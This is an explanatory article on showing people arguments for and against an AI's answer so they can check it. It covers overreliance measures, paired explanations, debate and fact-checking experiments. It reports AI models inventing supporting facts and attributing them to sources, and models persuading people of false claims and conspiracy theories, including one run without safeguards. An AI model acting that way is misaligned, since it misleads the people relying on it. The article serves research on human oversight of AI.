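# Showing people the case for and against an AI answer to help them check it

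## The problem of checking an AI answer, and the ways of showing two sides

A two-sided presentation gives a person reasons for and against an answer, usually one from an AI system, so that they can judge whether it is right. Most AI systems don't present their answers this way. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, typically gives its answer with a one-sided explanation, which contains only reasons for that answer. Researchers in human-computer interaction, argumentation theory and AI safety have proposed several two-sided alternatives and tested some of them with people.

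An AI answer is hard to check when the question is one that nobody can readily look up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked four language models what vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Step 3.5 Flash gave a 2007 Fiat 500, which it described as in keeping with her practical and resourceful nature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a 2016 Toyota Auris and cited an online database of cars in films. ChatGPT-5.5 named a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she has no car of her own and takes the bus. In the film she drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. All four answers were wrong and all four included supporting details, so a person who has one of them, and no copy of the film, has little basis for judging whether it is right.

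People in that position mostly go along with the AI. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six film questions of this kind and let people decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult Step 3.5 Flash declined 6% of the time. When accuracy earned no money, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2% right. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it on a 100-point scale. The researchers had picked questions the model nearly always gets wrong, so these figures don't estimate AI's effect on accuracy in general. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Shaw and Nave that found a similar pattern outside film trivia. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles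 and found that faulty AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached alone, while consulting the AI raised their confidence.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Older research on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse for these failures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may doubt a system and still follow it to save time.

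Suppose a person reads 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right, and accepts or rejects each one.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI answer is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

This person judges 82 answers correctly (76 + 6), which looks respectable and beats the 80 they would get by accepting everything. Underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. A more sceptical person who accepts 66 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones also judges 82 correctly (66 + 16), but with overreliance of 20%. Accuracy is the same for both people because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one and dominate the total. The problem gets worse as AI gets better. If 98 answers in 100 are right, a person who accepts everything without checking scores 98% despite accepting every wrong answer.

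Accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported underreliance.

Error rates also depend on the denominator. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the person in the table, false trust is 14 out of 90, about 16%, while overreliance is 70%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the paper's experiment, which used hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, a one-sided explanation lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9% but raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 54.2% to 58.0%. False trust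 fell because people also accepted many more of the right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted.

None of these ratios accounts for what the person would have thought without the AI. Someone who already believed that Monica drives a Fiat, and then reads the same thing from an AI, counts as overreliant even though the AI changed nothing. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis answer first, then see the AI's answer, and then can revise their own. About half of the 22 also compute two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began with a wrong answer switches to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began with the right answer keeps it despite wrong advice. The drawback of asking for an answer first is that few people outside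 a laboratory commit to one before they ask a chatbot, and doing so may well make them more careful.

Some experiments ask the judge (the person or model who decides which answer is right) for a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability that an answer is right and the truth (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. A judge who gives 90% to one right answer and 90% to one wrong answer scores ((0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.41. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the measure penalizes confident errors heavily.

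### Why a one-sided explanation is a weak check

Models can write convincing explanations for almost any answer, so a convincing explanation is not a good test of whether an answer is true. The prompt that Palod and colleagues used gives a model a problem and an answer and instructs it to explain why the answer is correct, without allowing for the answer being wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) similarly produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why they were correct. They noted that the results resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

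One of their questions was whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. The explanation for the trench, the correct answer, compares more than 20 divers with 12 astronauts. The explanation for the moon compares the same 12 astronauts with "only a few expeditions" to the trench and "fewer than 20 people". It reads just as smoothly, and a hurried reader may not notice that fewer than 20 can still be more than 12.

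When Kim and colleagues tested such texts on 308 people, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers probably started high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 74.0%, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by less, though with about 25 people in each group the smaller rise could be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict a student's result or a person's income with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An exploratory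 analysis suggests that many of the additional predictions they followed were wrong.

One-sided explanations can still help people catch errors. Three of the twelve wrong-answer explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contained contradictions, and people relied less on those. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations also helped on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People shown only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while people who also read an explanation corrected 47.5% and followed the AI more often when it was right. On visual pattern puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy. The groups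 had only 20 people each, but the difference makes sense because a logic question, unlike the question about Monica's car, has everything the reader needs on the page to test each step of the reasoning.

That reading fits a wider account of why people skip checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat the decision as a trade-off. People can spend time and effort solving the task themselves or verifying the AI's answer, or they can rely on the AI, which has no downside until it errs. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The researchers tested this by having people solve mazes with four exits, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the path to the AI's chosen exit reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take a lot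 of work to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance dropped to zero, though in a group of only 15 people. Overreliance was also lower when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The film experiments support that last point. With ten cents to win or lose on each question, people consulted the AI a little less and got more answers right. But mistakes about films can't be seen at a glance, as the wall could be, and checking a sentence about Monica's practical nature takes as much work as finding the answer from scratch. Links to sources can reduce that work. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to a bare wrong answer cut agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though people opened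 a link only about 28% of the time. Participants in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise gave the underlying evidence more weight than anything else, with or without an explanation. A two-sided presentation reduces the work by giving the reader a possible fault along with the answer, so the reader only has to decide whether the fault is real. But it also adds work because there is more to read.

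### Five formats

The formats differ in what the person sees, including whether the AI's answer is on the screen. In the illustrations below, the AI's answer is that Monica drives a Fiat 500, and most of the arguments come from the four models' replies.

With paired explanations, the person reads two short texts. One makes the case that Monica drives a Fiat 500, since a small, older car suits a practical and resourceful character. The other makes the case that she does not, since a database of film cars lists a Toyota as a main character's car. A single model can write both. Designers may show the AI's answer above the pair, as Palod and colleagues did, or leave it out so that neither text appears to be the system's own view.

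One method shows evidence for every option, starting from the possible answers instead of the AI's choice. The screen lists a Fiat, a Toyota, a scooter and no vehicle, with the points for and against each. It gives no recommendation to accept or reject, so the person has to choose.

An answer plus a critique shows the reader the AI's answer and its reason, with criticism of them below. If the AI answers that Monica drives a Fiat 500, the critique might point out that the answer cites no scene or source, and that a practical character could drive any small car. The critique doesn't have to defend another answer, so the reader may end up doubting the Fiat without knowing what Monica drives.

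An argument graph, technically called an argumentation framework, breaks the case into separate arguments, links each one to those it attacks or supports, and applies rules to decide which to accept. Here one node holds the argument for the Fiat. A second, the database entry for a Toyota, attacks it. A third attacks the second because the entry does not identify the character who drives the Toyota. Under a common rule, an argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it has been defeated. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the Toyota argument is defeated and the Fiat argument is accepted. The person sees this verdict with the graph and can dispute any node. In this case the verdict is false, because the rule can use only the arguments someone has entered.

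In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, usually over several turns. One defends the Fiat and the other a Toyota, and each can respond to the other's last point, which isn't possible when the two cases are written separately. Neither answer is marked as the AI's own. Some researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

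### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Much of the literature calls paired explanations "contrastive". The word has an older use in explainable AI, the field that tries to make how AI systems work understandable, where a contrastive explanation is an account of why one outcome occurred rather than another. For example, a developer might explain that a bank's model refused a loan rather than granting it because the applicant's income was too low, and that a higher income would have changed the result. On its own, this explanation is still one-sided because it contains no case for granting the loan.

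In fact-checking experiments, a "contrastive explanation" is a supporting and a refuting text shown together. Microsoft's design guidance page *Contrastive explanations* recommends this format as a possible remedy for overreliance, but warns that such remedies can backfire. It reproduces an example from the experiments of Si and colleagues, in which the claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The supporting text cites the 1989 flyby of Voyager 2 and a count of 14 moons. The refuting text cites the same flyby, but it counts proposals for future missions as further visits and treats 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13", errors that a reader can spot without knowing any astronomy.

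## How a pair of opposing arguments can show which side is right

The refuting text in the Neptune example contained visible errors because ChatGPT had to argue against a true claim. Paired arguments show which side is right only if the model regularly writes a better case for the true side than for the false one, and the reader notices which case is better.

### Writing the two cases

One model can write both cases, given a separate prompt for each. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a claim and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. They asked it to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true". For the opposing case, they used a separate prompt that ended in "false". They did not ask ChatGPT in either prompt which answer it would choose.

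ChatGPT judged claims much more accurately when it had the source passages. When Si and colleagues asked it for an ordinary one-sided explanation, in which it chose the answer itself, it judged 59.5% of claims correctly without the passages and 78.0% with them. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs found by the search lacked at least one sentence that a reader would need to check the claim, and ChatGPT judged only 67.6% of those claims correctly.

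Passages don't stop a model from inventing facts. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT's refuting text gave the correct rank, but its supporting text repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Reading both texts gives a person a reason to doubt the ranking, which the supporting text alone does not, and shows them which fact to look up. They still can't tell from the texts alone which rank is right.

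Sometimes both texts support the same answer. One false claim mentioned the "only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. The supporting text included the sentence "The claim is true", but readers noticed that, according to both texts, there was more than one sled. In several other cases, ChatGPT was asked to refute a claim but wrote that it was true. This agreement helps the reader if the model is right, since it suggests that the other side has no good case, but if the model has its facts wrong, both texts will support the wrong answer and the reader will see no disagreement.

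Some newer models decline to argue a side. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions to argue for the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4%, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. A refusal is hard to interpret because it may mean that the model has no good argument for the claim, or only that its developer trained it to avoid the subject.

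A model can also start defending an answer and then give up. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argued for assigned answers to science and logic puzzles. They conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they were assigned a wrong answer, and in 1 of the 1,467 where they were assigned the right one. Nearly half of the concessions came from one puzzle, which asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 gave up defending day 5 in more than half of its attempts.

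GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had already removed the puzzles with the most concessions, but on the remaining puzzles GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. A model that follows instructions more closely may therefore give the reader fewer of these clues.

### A simple model of the comparison

If the reader picks whichever argument seems more convincing, signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from noise, gives the chance that this argument is for the right side. The calculation is an illustration, not a result from an experiment with AI arguments.

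This calculation assumes that how convincing texts are follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread on both sides, and that texts for the true side are more convincing on average by *d* standard deviations. If the two texts vary independently, the difference between them (the true side's text minus the other) has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because their variances add up (1 + 1 = 2). The reader picks the true side whenever this difference is above zero, which has a probability of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *z*.

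| Average gap (*d*) | Correct with both texts | Correct with one text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |

The last column describes a reader who sees only the case for a claim and accepts the claim if the case is convincing enough. If half of the claims are true, the best cut-off is halfway between the average convincingness of the cases for true claims and for false ones, and the reader is right with probability Φ(*d*/2). Real readers probably do worse because they set the cut-off too low. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers that came with an explanation. A reader who sees the cases for and against doesn't need a cut-off because they can compare the two.

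Even when a pair of arguments helps people pick the right side, they can be right less often than if they had accepted the AI's answer. A person who sees only the two texts, and not which answer the AI chose, needs a gap of about 1.2 to be right as often as someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the gap has to be about 2.3.

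The formula also assumes that the reader has no prior leaning and no outside knowledge. A reader who already leans towards one side is more likely to choose it, which helps if that side is right and hurts if it is wrong. Outside knowledge usually helps, because the reader can recognise some of the false statements. How much these assumptions matter depends on the initial size of the gap, and experiments on persuasion give some idea of that size.

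### Whether true claims are easier to argue for

Apart from debates, most of the evidence comes from conversations in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. This evidence shows how persuasive each case is on its own, but doesn't directly show how people respond when they see both.

Jones and colleagues found that the model was modestly more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. They pooled 677 conversations in which the model argued against the person's initial answer and its record of earlier advice could not explain the result. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. If people switch whenever a case passes a fixed level of convincingness, those rates correspond to a gap of about 0.3. By the formula, someone comparing a pair of texts would then pick the right side about 59% of the time.

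This advantage depended on what people already knew. Among people who were 50% confident in their initial answer, the model was about equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. Among those who were 90% confident, right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident in a right answer were hard to talk out of it. So the advantage was clearest among people who already had some knowledge of the question and least needed the help.

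The arguments seem to matter too. In one experiment, some people talked with the model and others saw only a hint naming an answer. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, the model persuaded people of 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in conversation, while people shown hints followed 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the incorrect ones. Something in the exchange of reasons therefore gave right answers an advantage beyond how plausible they looked. Contradictions may be part of it, as with the sourdough puzzle, but concessions explain little of the pooled result. Only 12 of the 677 conversations contained a concession, and excluding those conversations reduced the advantage slightly, to just short of statistical significance.

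On conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that the truth had no consistent advantage, even though their fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. These results fit the finding about confidence, because participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. But very large changes of mind (40 points or more) were about twice as common when the model argued against a theory.

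The two sides became less equal when the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while its case against lowered belief by 11.0. The difference arose partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a reader may not notice by checking each sentence.

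An opposing text can supply the missing context. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for two-sided presentations, but the participants knew which side was the correction, unlike a reader who gets two unlabelled texts.

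### Whether better persuaders shrink the advantage

The available comparisons suggest that a more persuasive model strengthens the false case more than the true one, which would narrow the gap between them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired quiz takers with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

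| Adviser | Quiz takers who chose the right answer when the adviser argued for it | Quiz takers who chose the wrong answer when the adviser argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Claude outperformed humans by 3.5 points when arguing for the truth and by 10.3 points when arguing for a falsehood. The gap between the two columns also reflects what people already knew, because the figures include quiz takers who would have chosen the same answer without an adviser. The rate of right answers was already close to the maximum, so it had less room to rise.

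Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The humans persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time. Converted as before, the gap is about 0.8 for the humans and 0.4 for GPT-5. A reader who saw arguments for both answers could then pick the right one 72% of the time if humans wrote them and 62% if GPT-5 did. But the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The effect of a stronger persuader may also differ in a debate, where an opponent can reply.

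A more persuasive text can also be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. The number of factual claims a model made was the strongest predictor of how far it moved opinions. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised persuasion by 27% compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. But in one version of GPT-4o, the same instruction also lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

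The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So a long list of facts is weak evidence for either side, though it gives the reader more statements to check.

### Length, tone and order

Features that make a text more convincing without making it more likely to be right add noise to the comparison. If such features vary at random and double the variance on each side, the chance of picking the true text falls from 76% to 69% when the gap is 1.

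Length is the easiest of these features to control. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a test in which one model defends a known falsehood and another explains the truth, both under the same word limit. The limit prevents either side from winning just by writing more, although a model can still fit more claims into the same space.

In the same test, the model defending the falsehood is told to write forcefully and without any doubt, while the other is told to remain neutral. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident wording may be one reason Claude persuaded more people than the paid humans did. Their analysis of the language in the conversations found that Claude expressed more conviction, but they did not vary conviction separately.

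Marusich and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly in an experiment on predictions about students and incomes. They had GPT-4o write explanations in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style, keeping length and reading difficulty similar. The increase in reliance was statistically significant only for the neutral style and tapered off for the extreme one, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy.

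In signal detection terms, explanations that make people accept more right and more wrong answers lower the cut-off for accepting an answer without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. The exploratory analysis suggests this happened, since reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Persuasive wording also slowed people down. They took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen. The explanations argued only for the AI's prediction, so it remains unclear whether strong wording on both sides of a pair would cancel out.

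The order of the arguments can also favour one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could respond to the other side's latest argument and also had the last word. If the two texts are written separately, neither can respond to the other, but the one read last may still benefit. The judge was an AI, so the result may not carry over to people.

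A fixed pull towards the second text can greatly change an individual reader's chance of picking the true side. If the gap is one standard deviation and the pull is half a standard deviation, the reader picks the true side 86% of the time when it comes second and 64% of the time when it comes first. Random ordering prevents the pull from favouring true or false answers overall, but a reader who gets the true text first is still less likely to pick it than one who gets it second.

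### Arguing against the model's own answer

When one model writes both arguments, at least one of them usually opposes the answer the model would give on its own. If that made the argument noticeably worse, readers would have a clue to the model's own answer.

To test this, Carro and colleagues first asked four models the same questions repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which all four gave stable answers. The models then argued both for and against their own answers. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own answer. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told where they came from, it rated those against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. Arguments against a model's own answer may therefore seem better to a reader.

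The models' own positions may also have won more often because the judge shared the debaters' views. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the winning side was right.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues offers a partial comparison with human advisers. Advisers who argued for the answer they had originally given persuaded others 50% of the time, compared with 48% for those who argued against it. Their success depended much more on whether the assigned answer was right than on whether they had initially agreed with it.

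### The courtroom analogy and its limits

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) compares someone reading an AI's explanation to a judge in a courtroom. The paper treats most such explanations as arguments for a prediction rather than proofs of it. A path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, since anyone can trace it to the exit. Highlighted words in a hotel review may suggest that the review is fake but can't prove it. A judge who hears only one argument may give it too much weight, and the paper likens hearing the other side to due process.

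In a court, however, the two sides usually have a real dispute and collect their own evidence. A model that writes both texts from the same passages may create a dispute where none exists, and if the passages lack the deciding fact, neither text is likely to contain it. Reingold and colleagues instead take the opposing explanation from a second model, and only when that model predicts a different answer. When there are two possible answers and the models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so readers see a second case only when one of the models has made a mistake. This means the models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. In the study, they were wrong about 13% and 21% of the time, so they could have disagreed on at most about 34% of the reviews, and they disagreed on 10%. If both models make the same mistake, readers see no opposing explanation to alert them.

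Courts also have ways to deal with bad evidence. Lawyers can cross-examine witnesses, who risk punishment if they lie under oath. If an AI text misstates Joe Torre's ranking, the claim goes untested unless the reader looks it up. And when the evidence is evenly balanced, a court rules against the side that has the burden of proof. Someone who finds two AI texts equally convincing has no such rule, and may have to leave the question open or look for evidence elsewhere.

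## Two explanations side by side: the fact-checking experiments

The Neptune and Joe Torre examples come from the most direct test of paired explanations, a fact-checking experiment that Si and colleagues built in the summer of 2023 and published in June 2024. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which newer models have overtaken, so the results are little guide to how well a current model would write the two explanations. They are still useful because the experiment compared paired explanations with the obvious alternatives, including just giving people the source passages.

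### The 2023 experiment

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia pages to fool other people. Si and colleagues randomly selected 200 claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify, half true and half false. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put 16 in each of five groups. They told participants not to search the internet. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false, rated their confidence and wrote down how they had decided. That makes 1,600 judgments, although the paper reports 1,500.

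One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs the search system found for each claim, with the top one open and the others opened by clicking. A third group read ChatGPT's one-sided explanation, which included its verdict. A fourth read the supporting and refuting texts side by side, with no verdict. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

The researchers sorted the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was for 78% of them. They used the same sorting for every group, including the groups that never saw the verdict.

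| What people saw | Judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Judged correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paired explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help at all. The paired texts removed that harm. In the terms of the first section, overreliance fell from 65% to 44%, but underreliance rose from 13% to 27%. (Readers of the pair could not accept or reject a verdict they hadn't seen, so for them these figures count how often they ended up on the same side as ChatGPT.)

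Across all claims, people judged 74% correctly with the one-sided explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. They were much faster with the explanation, taking 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages and 2.7 minutes with both. Most of this difference comes from the amount of text. For the Neptune claim, the one-sided explanation is about 60 words long and the pair of explanations about 160, while ten passages of average length come to nearly 1,900.

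The gain on ChatGPT's errors and the loss on its right answers were both statistically significant, with reported p-values of 0.009 and 0.008. Si and colleagues mention a Bonferroni correction, which makes a test stricter when a study compares many things, but these values match uncorrected tests that look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.017 and 0.016, and correcting those for four comparisons would push both above the usual limit of 0.05, so the evidence for both the gain and the loss is moderate. The paired texts had no significant advantage over the passages on either kind of claim.

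People can catch more of an AI's errors simply by agreeing with it less often, so this improvement may not mean they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory offers a score that separates the two. To calculate it, researchers take the share of right AI answers that people agree with and the share of wrong ones, convert each to its position on the normal curve, and subtract the second number from the first. Someone who agrees equally often with right and wrong answers scores zero.

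The paper doesn't report this measure, but it can be calculated from the paper's averages. Readers of the one-sided explanation agreed with 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones, a separation of 0.74. Readers of the pair sided with ChatGPT on 73% of right verdicts and 44% of wrong ones, a separation of 0.76. The separation was 0.91 for readers of the passages and 0.25 for those who saw only the claim. These figures suggest that the second explanation made people side with ChatGPT less often but hardly helped them tell when it was wrong.

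### How readers chose between the texts

People who read both explanations said in 41.8% of their written reasons that they had compared the strength of the two cases. One found the refutation "more logically sound", and another felt that the supporting text was "trying too hard to make the claim true". In a further 26.9% of the reasons, readers noticed that both explanations pointed to the same answer, as with the *Citizen Kane* sled, and adopted it.

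The Joe Torre claim shows why comparing the strength of the two explanations can fail. Only the rank in the claim is false. The rest is true, including his four World Series titles with the Yankees. ChatGPT's supporting explanation adds that he managed the team from 1996 to 2007. Its refuting explanation confirms everything but the rank and adds that he won six pennants (league championships).

None of these details helps a reader decide whether he ranks third or fifth. Both texts cite Wikipedia and sound confident, and a reader can't work out his rank from his win total without knowing other managers' totals. The refuting text for the Neptune claim was easier to dismiss because readers could see its errors in the text itself.

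Si and colleagues use the Torre claim to explain why people who read both explanations did worse when ChatGPT's own verdict was right. Readers of the one-sided explanation could accept the verdict, while readers of both had to choose between two confident statements, and some chose the false one. Participants weren't allowed to search, but outside the laboratory the pair might work better because readers could look up the one disputed fact in seconds.

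People who read only the one-sided explanation sometimes caught ChatGPT's errors, most often because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of the time). For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. The claim was true. When readers rejected a correct verdict, they were usually relying on their own knowledge or guessing. One reader who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered a music room where inmates earned playing time for good behavior, but ChatGPT had correctly indicated that there was no such reward.

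Among people who read both explanations, the correlation between accuracy and time taken was almost exactly zero. They were less confident than people who read the passages, but this was true whether their judgments were right or wrong, so low confidence was a weak sign of a mistake.

### When the second text pays off

Which option gives higher accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the claims, people judge 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) of all claims correctly with the one-sided explanation and 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*) with the pair. The pair gains 0.21(1 − *p*) on the AI's errors and loses 0.14*p* on its right answers, so it gives higher overall accuracy only when *p* is below 0.21/0.35, or 60%.

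ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, well above that point. Out of 100 claims, the pair would lead people to reject about 10.9 more right answers (0.14 × 78) and accept about 4.6 fewer wrong ones (0.21 × 22) than the one-sided explanation would. Accuracy would be about 69% with the pair and 76% with the one-sided explanation. The reported average for the one-sided explanation is 74% because each person saw a different random set of claims. By the comparison formula in the previous section, 69% corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 between the true side's text and the false side's.

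Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, but one mistake is often worse than the other. A newspaper that prints a false claim has to publish a correction, while one that doubts a true claim spends a few minutes rechecking it. When the AI is right 78% of the time, the pair of explanations is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times (10.9/4.6) as harmful as rejecting a right one. This threshold rises steeply as the AI improves.

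| Share of AI answers that are right | An accepted error must cost at least this many times as much as a rejected right answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 78% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 98% | 33 |

The table is based on the assumption that people would respond to a better model's texts exactly as they did to GPT-3.5's, but they might not. A model that rarely errs may still write a weak case for the wrong side, making the pair more useful than the table suggests, or it may write a strong one, making the pair less useful.

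Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict without checking would have been right on 78% of the claims. That is more often than readers of the explanation, the pair or the passages, and about as often as people who had both the passages and the explanation (77% by the same calculation). But that person would also have accepted all 22 errors in every 100 claims. Readers of the pair would accept about 10 of those errors and wrongly reject about 21 right answers, so the pair is better than accepting everything if accepting an error is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

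These calculations use imprecise reported averages, so the existence of a trade-off is more certain than the 60% figure. Each group had only 16 people, their scores varied widely, and ChatGPT got only four or five of each person's 20 claims wrong. The true gain on ChatGPT's errors could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 38 points, and the true loss on its right answers anywhere from 4 to 24. A gain of 30 and a loss of 8 would raise the break-even point to 79%, while a gain of 12 and a loss of 20 would lower it to 38%.

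### Explaining the top two answers

An older experiment found much the same trade-off without a language model writing the arguments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test, while seeing an AI's recommendation and confidence score. Each group had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, roughly as accurate as the people were on their own.

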